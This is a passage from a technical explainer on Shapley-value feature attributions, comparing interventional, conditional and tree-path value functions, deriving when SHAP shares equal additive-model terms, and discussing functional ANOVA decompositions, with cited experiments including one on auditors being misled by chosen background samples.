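The $do$ on the left is Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, and the right-hand side is the interventional value function. On this view, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the wrong function, then arrived at the right one when they assumed independent features to save computation. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

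The intervention changes only the computer's input fields. A rise in a real applicant's income might cause their debt to fall, but the interventional function doesn't account for that. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats the interventional function as a special case of a broader causal value function that does follow effects among the real-world features. Despite their name, interventional shares don't predict what would happen if a person changed something in their life.

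Sundararajan and Najmi also object that conditional shares could mislead fairness audits. If a model obeys a rule against using some feature, a large conditional share for that feature could lead an auditor to conclude that the model broke the rule. In their test on 442 diabetes patients, the model used only three of ten features, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven.

Their other, practical objection is that estimating the conditional averages directly from the training rows can give every feature an equal share, regardless of what the model does. This happens when no other row shares an exact value with the input. Knowing the value of any single feature then identifies the row, so whichever feature joins first gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and each feature is first equally often. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes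 data was enough to produce this result. Counting nearby values as matches prevents it, but the shares then depend on how close a value must be to count.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional distribution as typically unknown, so even with the better estimators that exist, every conditional share depends on a second model, one of the data. The paper also calls the conditional version standard, which doesn't fit common software well, since Kernel SHAP and one of the two main forms of TreeSHAP estimate the interventional version.

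### The case against impossible inputs

Defenders of the conditional version object that the interventional one overwrites some of a row's values with another row's, which can produce combinations that never occur, such as a two-year-old with a mortgage. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values, the model's output for such inputs has little practical relevance, and shares based on it can mislead when features are strongly dependent.

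Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make this point more precisely in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Two models can give identical predictions for every case that occurs and differ only on cases that don't. Their conditional shares are the same, because the conditional function evaluates the models only on cases that occur, but their interventional shares can differ.

The three versions of the Fiji and Peru model, which agree on every training row, show how much interventional and conditional shares can differ. The country terms for the Fiji prediction are 84.55, 0 and 100, and these are also the country's interventional shares when the training rows are the background. The country's conditional share is 50 in all three versions, because knowing either feature alone identifies the Fiji row and raises the expected prediction from 450 to 550, so the two features split the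 100 equally. The conditional function therefore removes the ambiguity in the model terms and interventional shares, but it no longer distinguishes the three models.

Frye and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this ambiguity. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional share for sex, aggregated over the dataset, was zero. The conditional shares of the two models were similar.

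If the new model no longer uses the sex field, a share of zero is correct for that input. But it doesn't show whether men and women with typical records still get different predictions, since the model can reconstruct sex from other features. The zero should therefore not reassure an auditor who cares about indirect discrimination. The conditional share also has a limitation, because it can't show whether the model uses the sex field or reconstructs sex from other features.

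A second experiment in the same paper tests whether interventional shares find the right features. Each row of the artificial data had 20 features, normally all near 0 or all near 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five features were near the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should give those five features the five largest shares. Interventional explanations failed to do so in about a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional explanations failed because they mix values from different rows. Combining half of a row of zeros with half of a row of ones creates an outlier, so the model was flagging inputs that the explanation method itself had produced.

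This is strong evidence that mixed inputs can ruin an explanation, but the test gave the conditional method one advantage. Frye and colleagues had generated the data, so they could sample the conditional distributions directly. An analyst with real data has to estimate those distributions, which may introduce a different kind of error.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports another argument for the conditional approach, which is that no other approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This argument is stronger if a coalition represents partial knowledge of a case than if it represents a set of inputs that someone has fixed, as Janzing and colleagues understand it. Enouen and Liu also prefer the conditional version, because they think the alternatives overemphasize the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistical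 structure. However, a reader who wants to compare shares with model terms needs that emphasis on the algebra.

### Choosing by purpose

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes the choice as a catch-22, since the conditional option requires a model of how the features are related and the interventional option evaluates the original model on inputs unlike its training data. Chen and colleagues are less pessimistic, arguing that interventional shares are true to the model, conditional shares are true to the data, and the better choice depends on the application. They give an example application for each.

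The first is a lender that has to tell applicants why their risk is high. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loan records and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley value. Following each ranking, they set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time, and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. The risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost certain for a linear model, because the interventional value of feature $i$, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. But the test does show that conditional values can direct people towards features that make no difference to the decision.

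The second example is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional shares recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional shares, because the conditional method also gave shares to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated gene. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further tests, who has no particular reason to prefer the gene that the lasso kept.

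Changing the model can also spread the credit. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features, the interventional shares also reflected the correlations better. An analyst who wants to explain the data can therefore change either the value function or the model. The advantage of changing the model is that its terms change too and can still be checked against the shares.

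Impossible inputs are also a weaker objection when the goal is to understand the model itself. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that a person may want to know how a model behaves outside its training data. For example, a developer might check what happens when a sensor fails. The objection applies fully when someone uses the same numbers to draw conclusions about the world.

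### The value function inside TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is a family of fast algorithms for decision trees and models that add up many trees. Its two main variants use different value functions. The interventional variant fills in absent features from background rows. The path-dependent variant uses counts stored in the trees during training, so it needs no background rows.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives the path-dependent rule formally. Start at the top of a tree $T$ and let $i$ be the feature that the first split tests. Then

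$$v_{\text{tree}}(S; T) = \begin{cases} v_{\text{tree}}(S; T_x) & \text{if } i \in S,\\[4pt] \dfrac{n_L}{n}\,v_{\text{tree}}(S; T_L) + \dfrac{n_R}{n}\,v_{\text{tree}}(S; T_R) & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

Here $T_L$ and $T_R$ are the left and right branches, $T_x$ is the branch the input would take, and $n_L$, $n_R$ and $n$ are the numbers of training rows that went left, went right and reached the split. If the feature is present, the algorithm follows $T_x$. If it is absent, the algorithm follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the number of training rows that went each way. It repeats this at every split until it reaches the leaves, which hold the outputs. For a model with many trees, it adds up the trees' results.

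The running example can be written as a tree that tests $x_1$ first or one that tests $x_2$ first, and both compute $2x_1 + x_1x_2$ for every input. With the earlier 40/10/10/40 data as the training set, the exact results at (1,1) are as follows.

| Value function | Only $x_1$ present | Only $x_2$ present | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
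| Conditional | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Tree path, $x_1$ tested first | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Tree path, $x_2$ tested first | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The tree-path function combines features of the conditional and interventional functions. When the first feature tested is present, the algorithm enters one branch and uses counts from that branch alone, which amounts to conditioning on the feature. When only the second feature is present, the algorithm averages over the first split using counts from all the rows, as the interventional function would. In both trees, the tree-path function gives the feature tested first a larger share than either of the other value functions does. Frye and colleagues noticed this tendency in a model of drug use, where TreeSHAP roughly followed the interventional shares but gave more to the most predictive feature, which trees tend to test early.

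*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* constructs two such trees whose most important features differ for at least 27% of the data. The trees compute the same function and their first splits are almost equally good by the usual training criteria, so small changes in the data could decide which one an algorithm builds. Liu and colleagues prove that path-dependent values need not approach the interventional ones even with unlimited data.

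The original paper on the algorithm presented it as a way to estimate conditional values. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes the algorithm's failure to do this to an implicit assumption that the features a tree splits on are independent of the rest. Sundararajan and Najmi asked Scott Lundberg, the algorithm's lead developer, what distribution it assumed, and he answered that it was the one "generated by the tree". If the features are independent, the path-dependent and interventional functions are the same.

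Two TreeSHAP charts of the same model can therefore differ solely because they use different variants, so a reader first needs to know which variant produced a chart. In the SHAP library, the `feature_perturbation` setting selects the variant, either `"interventional"` or `"tree_path_dependent"`. According to Liu and colleagues, the SHAP functions built into XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for tree models, use the path-dependent variant.

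The interventional variant depends only on what the model computes, but its running time grows with the size of the background, which encourages people to use small ones. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* cites the library documentation's recommendation of 100 to 1,000 rows. Small backgrounds vary at random, and some analysts instead summarize a large one with k-means clustering, which introduces its own errors. A small background also gives whoever selects the rows some control over the result.

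### Hiding a feature with a chosen background

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows how a company could use that control to pass an audit. In the paper's scenario, a model gives one group better outcomes than another, and the company claims that legitimate features explain the gap. The auditor checks this claim with Shapley values, explaining predictions for the disadvantaged group against a background drawn from the other group. If the sensitive feature accounted for a large share of the gap, that would mean the model relies on it directly. For privacy reasons, the company gives the auditor only a sample of rows from each group.

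The company manipulates the background, but leaves the model unchanged and samples the disadvantaged group honestly. Because an interventional share is an average over background rows, the company can calculate the sensitive feature's share against each row and then favour the rows that make it small. It also limits how far the selection shifts the distribution of the model's outputs, because the auditor has the outputs for everyone in both groups and can test whether the sample's outputs look like a random draw. The company keeps adjusting the selection until it usually passes those tests.

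In experiments on four real datasets, including census incomes and criminal-justice records, the method cut the size of the sensitive feature's share by up to 90% without detection. In the income data, gender went from the most negative share to sixth place. Repeating the calculation would not expose the fraud, because the auditor would be using the same selected rows. An auditor could prevent this by drawing the background rows independently.

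The attack depends on interactions. Every row from the disadvantaged group has one value of the sensitive feature and every background row has the other, so in a purely additive model, explained on the scale of its sum, the feature's share would be the difference between the same two model terms whichever rows the company picked. Other backgrounds can still make a feature's share misleadingly small in an additive model. In the earlier example, $3x_1 + 2x_2$, a background in which 90% of the rows have $x_1 = 1$ reduced a term of 3 to a share of 0.3. If $x_1$ were the sensitive feature, the chart would make it look minor, while the model's list of terms would still show the 3.

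## When the two breakdowns must agree

A hand-picked background could not hide the sensitive feature in a purely additive model, and the reason is a general one. For an additive model and the interventional value function, every Shapley value equals the feature's centred term:

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)].$$

The functions can have any shape, and it makes no difference how strongly the features are correlated.

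### Deriving the identity

Take an additive model, $f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. For a coalition $S$ and a random background row $X$, the interventional value function is

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[c + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} f_j(X_j)\Big].$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the terms of the present features don't vary, so

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = c + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

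This step relies on additivity. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) writes the interventional value function as an integral over the joint distribution of the absent features, which includes the correlations between them. But each summand here contains only one feature, so its average depends only on that feature's own distribution. The average of a product such as $X_1X_2$ would also depend on how the two features vary together.

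Now let feature $i$ join the coalition. Its actual term replaces its average term, and every other summand stays the same:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{\text{int}}(S) = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)].$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $S$, so the feature adds the same amount whenever it joins. Its average contribution over all orders is therefore that amount.

The three-row EBM makes a good check because its two features are completely dependent. The value of the coalition that contains only the country is the average prediction when Fiji is combined with the number from each training row. Those predictions are 576.83, 550 and 476.83, which average 534.55. The average prediction with no features present is 450, so the country adds 84.55 if it joins first. If it joins second, it raises the value from 465.45 to 550, which is also 84.55. The EBM's table has the same number for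 Fiji. Two of the three combinations never occurred in training, but the country's term is the same in all of them, so they can't make its Shapley value differ from its term.

A different reference changes only the zero point. With a single baseline $x'$ instead of a background, the share is $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$. A baseline with Peru as the country would therefore give Fiji a share of 126.83, the same as its term in the linear model with Peru as the reference level. If the background differs from the data used for centring, each feature's share differs from its centred term by a constant. An analyst can check for this by subtracting each feature's share from its term in several rows. If the difference for each feature is the same in every row, the two breakdowns differ only in their zero points.

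Every order of joining gives the same result, so a program needs only one average per feature. For a model with 20 features, it computes 20 averages instead of evaluating a million coalitions. Even a program that samples only a few orders gets the exact answer, provided it uses the same full background throughout.

The argument also works for groups of features. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) shows that the value function of a model $g(x_A) + h(x_B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are separate groups, splits in the same way. The features in $B$ are dummies in $g$, so the shares of the features in $A$ add up to $g(x_A) - \mathbb{E}[g(X_A)]$, even if $g$ contains interactions. If $A$ is a single feature, its share equals its centred term, however complicated $h$ is.

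### What correlation does to the conditional version

With the conditional value function, the average term of an absent feature is $\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j) \mid X_S = x_S]$, which depends on the coalition $S$. A feature that joins the coalition therefore contributes its own term and also changes the average terms of the absent features correlated with it. If all the features are independent, the present ones give no information about the absent ones, and the identity holds again.

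The recovery theorem of Bordt and von Luxburg covers both value functions. It concerns models whose interaction terms involve at most $n$ features, and an extension of Shapley values that has a separate entry for every group of up to $n$ features. These values recover a way of writing the model as a sum of such terms if either of two conditions holds:

- the value function is interventional, or
- the value function is conditional and the features are independent.

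With $n = 1$, the extended values are ordinary Shapley values and the model is a plain additive one.

The proof measures how much a group of features contributes beyond what its smaller subgroups contribute. For two features, this is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

In a plain additive model, every summand omits at least one of the two features. Adding the omitted feature to a coalition doesn't change that summand's average, so the summand's four averages in the expression cancel in pairs. They don't cancel for the conditional function if the omitted feature carries information about the one in the summand.

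Bordt and von Luxburg show with a two-feature model that the theorem can't do without independence. The model is $x_1 + x_2$, and both features follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation $\rho$. The conditional Shapley value of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1 = \Big(1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big)x_1 - \frac{\rho}{2}x_2,$$

and that of $x_2$ is the same with the features exchanged. With a correlation of 0.8, this gives:

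| Input | Centred terms and interventional shares | Conditional shares |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1.4 and −0.4 |
| (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 1.8 and −1.8 |

At (1,0), learning that $x_1$ is 1 raises the expected value of $x_2$ to 0.8 and the expected output to 1.8. Learning that $x_2$ is 0 then lowers the expected output to 1. The value of $x_2$ is exactly average, so its additive term is 0, but its Shapley share is negative because 0 is below the 0.8 expected given $x_1$. The two breakdowns match at (1,1) even though they differ at (1,0), so a match on a single row is poor evidence that they measure the same quantity.

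Enouen and Liu generalize the example. They split a model into components built from conditional averages, one for every set of features, and prove that conditional Shapley values describe a class of models faithfully only if no model in it has a component for more than one feature. When features are correlated, an additive model can have such a component. For example, the model $x_1 + x_2$ has a component of $-\rho(x_1 + x_2)$ for the pair. Each feature's own component includes its term and the average of the other term given that feature, so the pair's component subtracts what was counted twice. The model's formula has no interaction term, so this interaction comes from the data. Enouen and Liu call it a redundant interaction.

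To test whether to trust SHAP on a dataset, they also propose training an additive model and checking whether it matches the black-box model's accuracy. When they predicted tree species from features such as altitude and soil type, a plain additive model reached 72.4% accuracy, a neural network 80.4%, and an additive model with some interaction terms 82.2%. The test helps show whether a task needs interaction terms, but passing it doesn't mean that conditional shares will match model terms. If the true relationship were $x_1 + x_2$, an additive model would fit it perfectly, and the conditional shares would still differ from the terms whenever the features were correlated.

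### Inferring additivity from the shares

The identity has a converse, which Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, derive in one line. By efficiency, the prediction is always the average prediction plus the shares:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \phi_1(x) + \dots + \phi_n(x).$$

If each $\phi_j$ depends only on its own feature, the right-hand side is a constant plus one function per feature, so the model is additive.

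A SHAP dependence plot gives a visual check of this agreement. It has one point per row, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its share on the vertical axis. If the model is additive and the shares are interventional, all the points lie on one curve, and the difference in height between two points is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from one value to the other.

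In other models the plot can mislead, as Günther and colleagues show with a model that predicts heart disease. Among a patient and 50 similar patients, age's share rises with age, which suggests that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older. But when the researchers raised the patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the prediction fell. The shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change with age, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

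The converse requires each share to depend only on its own feature for every possible input, and a plot covers only some inputs. If no two rows have the same value of a feature, which is common for precise measurements, some curve passes through all the points even if the shares also depend on other features. An analyst can check whether rows with nearly equal values have nearly equal shares.

Günther and colleagues prove that a model is close to additive in a region if each feature's share there depends almost entirely on that feature's value. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the variance that remains in any feature's share within the region once that feature's value is known. Then some additive model matches $f$ in the region with a mean squared error of at most $n^2\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of features. An analyst can find such a model by fitting one curve to each feature's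 shares and adding the curves. For example, if a model has ten features and each share has a standard deviation of 0.01 around its curve, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and the additive model's root-mean-square error is at most 0.1. The error limit grows with the number of features because the shares could all deviate from their curves in the same direction.

### Features that a tree model keeps separate

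Many models are additive in some features but not in others. Libraries such as XGBoost, which build models that sum many decision trees, let the user keep a feature from sharing a tree with any other. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proves that for such a feature, TreeSHAP gives the feature's own curve, shifted by a constant.

The proof goes tree by tree. In a tree that never tests the feature, the feature's share is 0 by the dummy axiom. In a tree that tests only that feature, its share is the tree's whole output minus a constant, by efficiency. Adding up these shares gives the result, which holds for both the interventional and the path-dependent variants of TreeSHAP, however the features are correlated. For the path-dependent variant, the constant for each single-feature tree is the tree's average output over the training data.

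Mayer illustrated this with 82,017 simulated insurance claims for workplace injuries. In a model whose trees had only one split each, each plotted feature's shares ran parallel to the curve showing how the average prediction responds to it. A second model kept only the date and the worker's sex separate and let the other eight features interact. Those two features' shares still followed their curves exactly, while the shares of the others were scattered.

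For path-dependent TreeSHAP, the model must compute an additive function, and its trees must also keep the feature separate. A single tree that tests $x_1$ and then $x_2$ can compute the additive function $x_1 + x_2$, but it doesn't keep the features separate. In the earlier data, where the two features match in 80% of rows, both centred terms at (1,1) are 0.5. The path-dependent shares are 0.65 for $x_1$ and 0.35 for $x_2$, so the feature tested first again gets more. Interventional TreeSHAP gives 0.5 for each.

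### Why the output scale must match

The identity applies on the scale where the model adds its terms. For a classifier, this is usually the log-odds, but many programs break down the probability by default or let the user choose. Suppose a model computes log-odds of −1 + 2 + 1, where −1 is the intercept and 2 and 1 are the terms of two features, and that both terms are 0 for the baseline input.

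| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 0.269 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 0.731 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0 | 0.500 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 |

On the log-odds scale, the Shapley values are 2 and 1, the same as the terms. On the probability scale, $x_1$ adds 0.462 if it joins first and 0.381 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is about 0.421. $x_2$ adds 0.231 or 0.150, so its Shapley value is about 0.190. Each feature's effect now depends on whether the other is present, although the score has no interaction term. The curved link function creates this interaction, because the same step in log-odds changes the probability more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

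A term's probability share also depends on the rest of the score, so there is no fixed conversion from one to the other. If the intercept were 3 instead of −1, the terms would still be 2 and 1, but the probability shares would be about 0.028 and 0.017. Changing the intercept does not change the shares on the log-odds scale.

Mayer notes that some versions of TreeSHAP report shares on the scale of the sum, where they match the curves. The insurance model predicted the logarithm of the expected cost of a claim. A claim from a woman scored about 0.32 higher than an otherwise identical claim from a man, so its predicted cost was about 1.38 times as high. The difference in dollars varies from claim to claim.

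### Tests on models with known terms

Additive models let us test an explanation program against a known answer. In 2023, Bordt and von Luxburg did this for one EBM without interaction terms, which they trained on Californian census data to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings on the EBM's score, before the link function. For the feature that records the area where a person works, they plotted the shares over the EBM's own curve. The points lay almost exactly on the curve, even though it was a jagged series of steps. This is convincing for that feature, but they judged the match by eye and presented it as a simple example.

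*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) reports a much larger comparison from the same year. Carmichael and Scheirer randomly generated 2,000 formulas with 2 to 1,024 features and interaction terms of up to three features, then compared the output of several explanation methods with the formulas' terms. Some earlier evaluations had compared SHAP values directly with a linear model's coefficients, which are different quantities even when SHAP is exact. Carmichael and Scheirer avoided this mistake by adding the average of each true term back to the SHAP values.

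To compare one share per feature with terms that involve several features, Carmichael and Scheirer also linked each term to the features it uses, grouped everything that was linked, and compared the totals for each group. If a model has a term for $x_1$ and another for $x_2$ and $x_3$ jointly, the share of $x_1$ has to match the first term and the shares of $x_2$ and $x_3$ together have to match the second. This is a fair test of Shapley values, because the identity holds for separate groups, but it can't test how a method divides credit within a group. In the running example, $2x_1 + x_1x_2$, both features belong to one group, so the procedure would only check that 2.5 + 0.5 equals 2 + 1. They separately reported how closely the groups matched individual terms, so that readers could recognize matches that were uninformative for this reason.

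SHAP came closest to the true terms on the random formulas, but every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas. LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for inputs near the one being explained, produced them for 39%, and SHAPR, the study's name for conditional Shapley values from the shapr package, produced them for 40%. LIME seemed to improve with more features because it explained only the simpler of the large formulas.

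Carmichael and Scheirer then trained additive models, some with interaction terms, on real data. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions have the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated.

| Data | Model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Spline GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 |
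| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Spline GAM | 0.000 | not run | 0.781 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Neural network | 0.001 | not run | 0.062 |
| Home loans (FICO) | Spline GAM | 0.003 | not run | 0.949 |
| Home loans (FICO) | Neural network | 0.001 | not run | 0.193 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 |

The paper's answer to the question in its title is a nuanced "no", mainly because of the results with many features and interactions. The SHAP column nevertheless agrees well with the identity. The experiments used interventional Kernel SHAP, so exact shares would have matched every group total, and the remaining errors must come from the calculation. One likely source is the background, which was reduced to k-means clusters, because a curve's average over cluster centres generally differs from its average over the data.

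Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse than SHAP, since it is meant to improve on SHAP when features are dependent. On the real data, part of SHAPR's "error" is a difference in definition, because it estimates conditional shares, which differ from model terms when features are correlated. This doesn't explain the results on the random formulas, where the features were generated independently and the two kinds of share are then the same. SHAPR's poor results there point to estimation problems.

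LIME's results also partly reflect a different definition of a contribution. For LIME, the study multiplied the local slope for a feature by the feature's value. For a term of $x^2$ at $x = 1$, the slope is 2, so the contribution would be 2, although the term is 1.

R-bloggers' *SHAP Values of Additive Models* (2024) describes a smaller but stricter test of the identity. It uses 100 rows and three features, with correlations of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.58 between them. It fits two additive models, a regression with polynomial curves and a set of boosted trees with one split each. For each model, it computes the shares with three algorithms: Kernel SHAP, a calculation over every coalition, and a fast method for that type of model. The Python version checks that the results agree to within one part in a trillion. The regression's coefficient for the yes-or-no feature also equals the difference between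 that feature's two shares, 1.112096. For the trees, the fast method was TreeSHAP without a background, so the path-dependent variant also matched.

According to R-bloggers, the two breakdowns no longer agree exactly when the background differs from the training data, or when a model has more than about ten features and the program has to sample. The warning about the background follows from the identity. The warning about sampling is too broad for additive models, because each feature gets the same share whatever order the features join in. For these models, sampling causes differences only if the program also varies the background rows or leaves some features out of its calculation to save time.

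*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned the explanations of four kinds of black-box model into additive predictors and tested how well these predicted the original outcome. The predictor built from SHAP scored 0.895, where 1 is perfect, and the one built from LIME scored 0.845. An additive spline model fitted directly to the outcome scored 0.900. These results suggest that someone who wants an additive description of the data gains little by training a black box and then explaining it. They don't test the identity, because the explained models were not additive.

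### Conditions for agreement

A feature's Shapley value equals its model term if all of the following hold:

- The feature appears in no interaction term. If this is true of every feature, the whole breakdown agrees.
- Both breakdowns use the scale on which the model adds up its terms, such as log-odds.
- The value function is interventional or uses a single baseline. The conditional function also works if the features are independent, and path-dependent TreeSHAP works if no tree combines the feature with another.
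- The term and the Shapley value have the same zero point, which is the term's average over the background or its value at the baseline.
- The program computes the Shapley values exactly, or samples only the orders of joining and keeps the background fixed.

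## Interaction terms and how Shapley values split them

A feature's Shapley value includes a fixed fraction of each interaction term the feature appears in: half of a pair term, a third of a triple term, and so on. These terms may differ from the model's own terms, because there are many ways to write the same function with interaction terms.

### Moving effects into and out of a pair term

For any numbers $a$ and $b$, the running example, $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$, is equal to

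$$(2+b)\,x_1 + a\,x_2 - ab + (x_1-a)(x_2-b),$$

because multiplying out the last product cancels everything extra. Four versions give these terms at (1,1):

| $a$ and $b$ | Constant | Term of $x_1$ | Term of $x_2$ | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ and ½ | −0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Unlike the three versions of the Fiji and Peru model, which agreed only on the training rows, these four agree on every possible input, so no amount of data could give a reason to prefer one of them.

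Functional ANOVA, named after the analysis of variance, settles the matter with a rule: an interaction term may not contain anything that a function of fewer features could express. Rewriting a model to obey this rule is called purification. For a pair term, the rule means that the term averages zero over either feature when the other is held fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{12}(X_1,X_2)\mid X_1] = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[f_{12}(X_1,X_2)\mid X_2] = 0.$$

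Wassily Hoeffding worked out the case of independent features in 1948, and Charles Stone extended it to dependent ones in 1994. In 2007 Giles Hooker restated it as the optimization problem of finding, among all sets of terms that obey the rule, the set whose sum has the smallest average squared distance from the model.

When the features are independent, a feature's main effect is the average prediction given that feature's value, minus the overall average, and the pair term is whatever remains. Suppose all four combinations in the example are equally likely. The overall average is 1.25. The average prediction is 2.5 when $x_1 = 1$ and 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$, so the purified terms at (1,1) are 1.25 for $x_1$, 0.25 for $x_2$ and 0.25 for the pair. With the constant of 1.25, they add up to 3.

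Correlated features need more work. In 2020 Benjamin Lengerich and colleagues published an algorithm for this, which Enouen and Liu describe as repeated refinement along one feature's axis after another. Take the earlier background, in which the two features match in 80% of rows, and start with the pair term $x_1x_2$:

1. When $x_1 = 1$, the pair term averages 0.8. Move that 0.8 into the term of $x_1$, which leaves 0.2 in the pair term at (1,1) and −0.8 at (1,0).
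2. The pair term now averages 0.16 when $x_2 = 1$ and −0.16 when $x_2 = 0$. Move these amounts into the term of $x_2$, which leaves 0.04 at (1,1).
3. The second step has upset the averages for $x_1$, so return to the first step and continue until every average is zero.

The pair term at (1,1) starts at 1, moves to 0.2, 0.04, 0.136 and 0.078, and settles at 0.1. With independent features, one round is enough. Enouen and Liu note that the method has no clear guarantees, requires cutting continuous features into intervals, and has so far succeeded only with terms of two or three features.

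The purified pair term is 0.25 for one background and 0.1 for the other, although the model and the input are the same. A purified term therefore depends on both the model and the distribution, and anyone who reports the term should name the distribution.

### Exact formulas for dependent features

Recent work replaces the repeated steps with explicit formulas. For features that are 0 or 1, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, show that a purified pair term must equal a constant divided by the probability of the combination, with a plus sign where the two features match and a minus sign where they differ. In the example, that is $c/0.4$ at (0,0) and (1,1), and $-c/0.1$ at the other two inputs. The constant follows from the combination

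$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1.$$

Single-feature terms cancel out of this expression, so the pair term's contribution must equal 1. This gives $2c/0.4 + 2c/0.1 = 25c = 1$, so $c = 0.04$ and the pair term at (1,1) is 0.1, as before.

With more features, the constants come from a system of linear equations. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to features with any number of categories. Ordinary computers can solve the full system for up to about 10,000 combinations of categories. For larger problems, the method relies on real data usually containing only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

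The decomposition is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination has a nonzero probability. In the Fiji and Peru data, only three of the six combinations occur, so neither training nor the formula can determine whether the country or the number should get the credit. In such cases the researchers prefer the simplest decomposition, with as few high-order terms as possible, which is a sensible convention that doesn't follow from the data.

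A companion paper, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), covers continuous features. It builds the terms from standard polynomials divided by the probability density of the features involved. It assumes that the features lie in a bounded box and that the density is nowhere zero inside it, so every combination of values in the box must be possible. The formula is exact, but an analyst still has to estimate its coefficients from a sample, and the paper leaves the accuracy of those estimates to later work. In its experiments, terms of one and two features often captured most of the variation in a model's output.

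### The equal-split formula

Every value function also implies a decomposition of its own. The implied term for a group of features $S$ is the part of $v(S)$ that no smaller group accounts for:

$$m_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For a single feature this is $v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$, and for a pair it is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

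$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m_S}{|S|} = m_{\{i\}} + \frac12 \sum_{\text{pairs}} m_S + \frac13 \sum_{\text{triples}} m_S + \dots,$$

where the sums run over the groups that contain $i$. Game theorists have long known this formula, and Bordt and von Luxburg use it to connect Shapley values with additive models. The reason for the equal split is the same as for the landlord and the peasant. The amount $m_S$ appears only once every member of $S$ is present, so it goes to whichever member joins last, and each is last equally often.

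With the uniform independent background, the implied terms are the purified ones, and the formula gives

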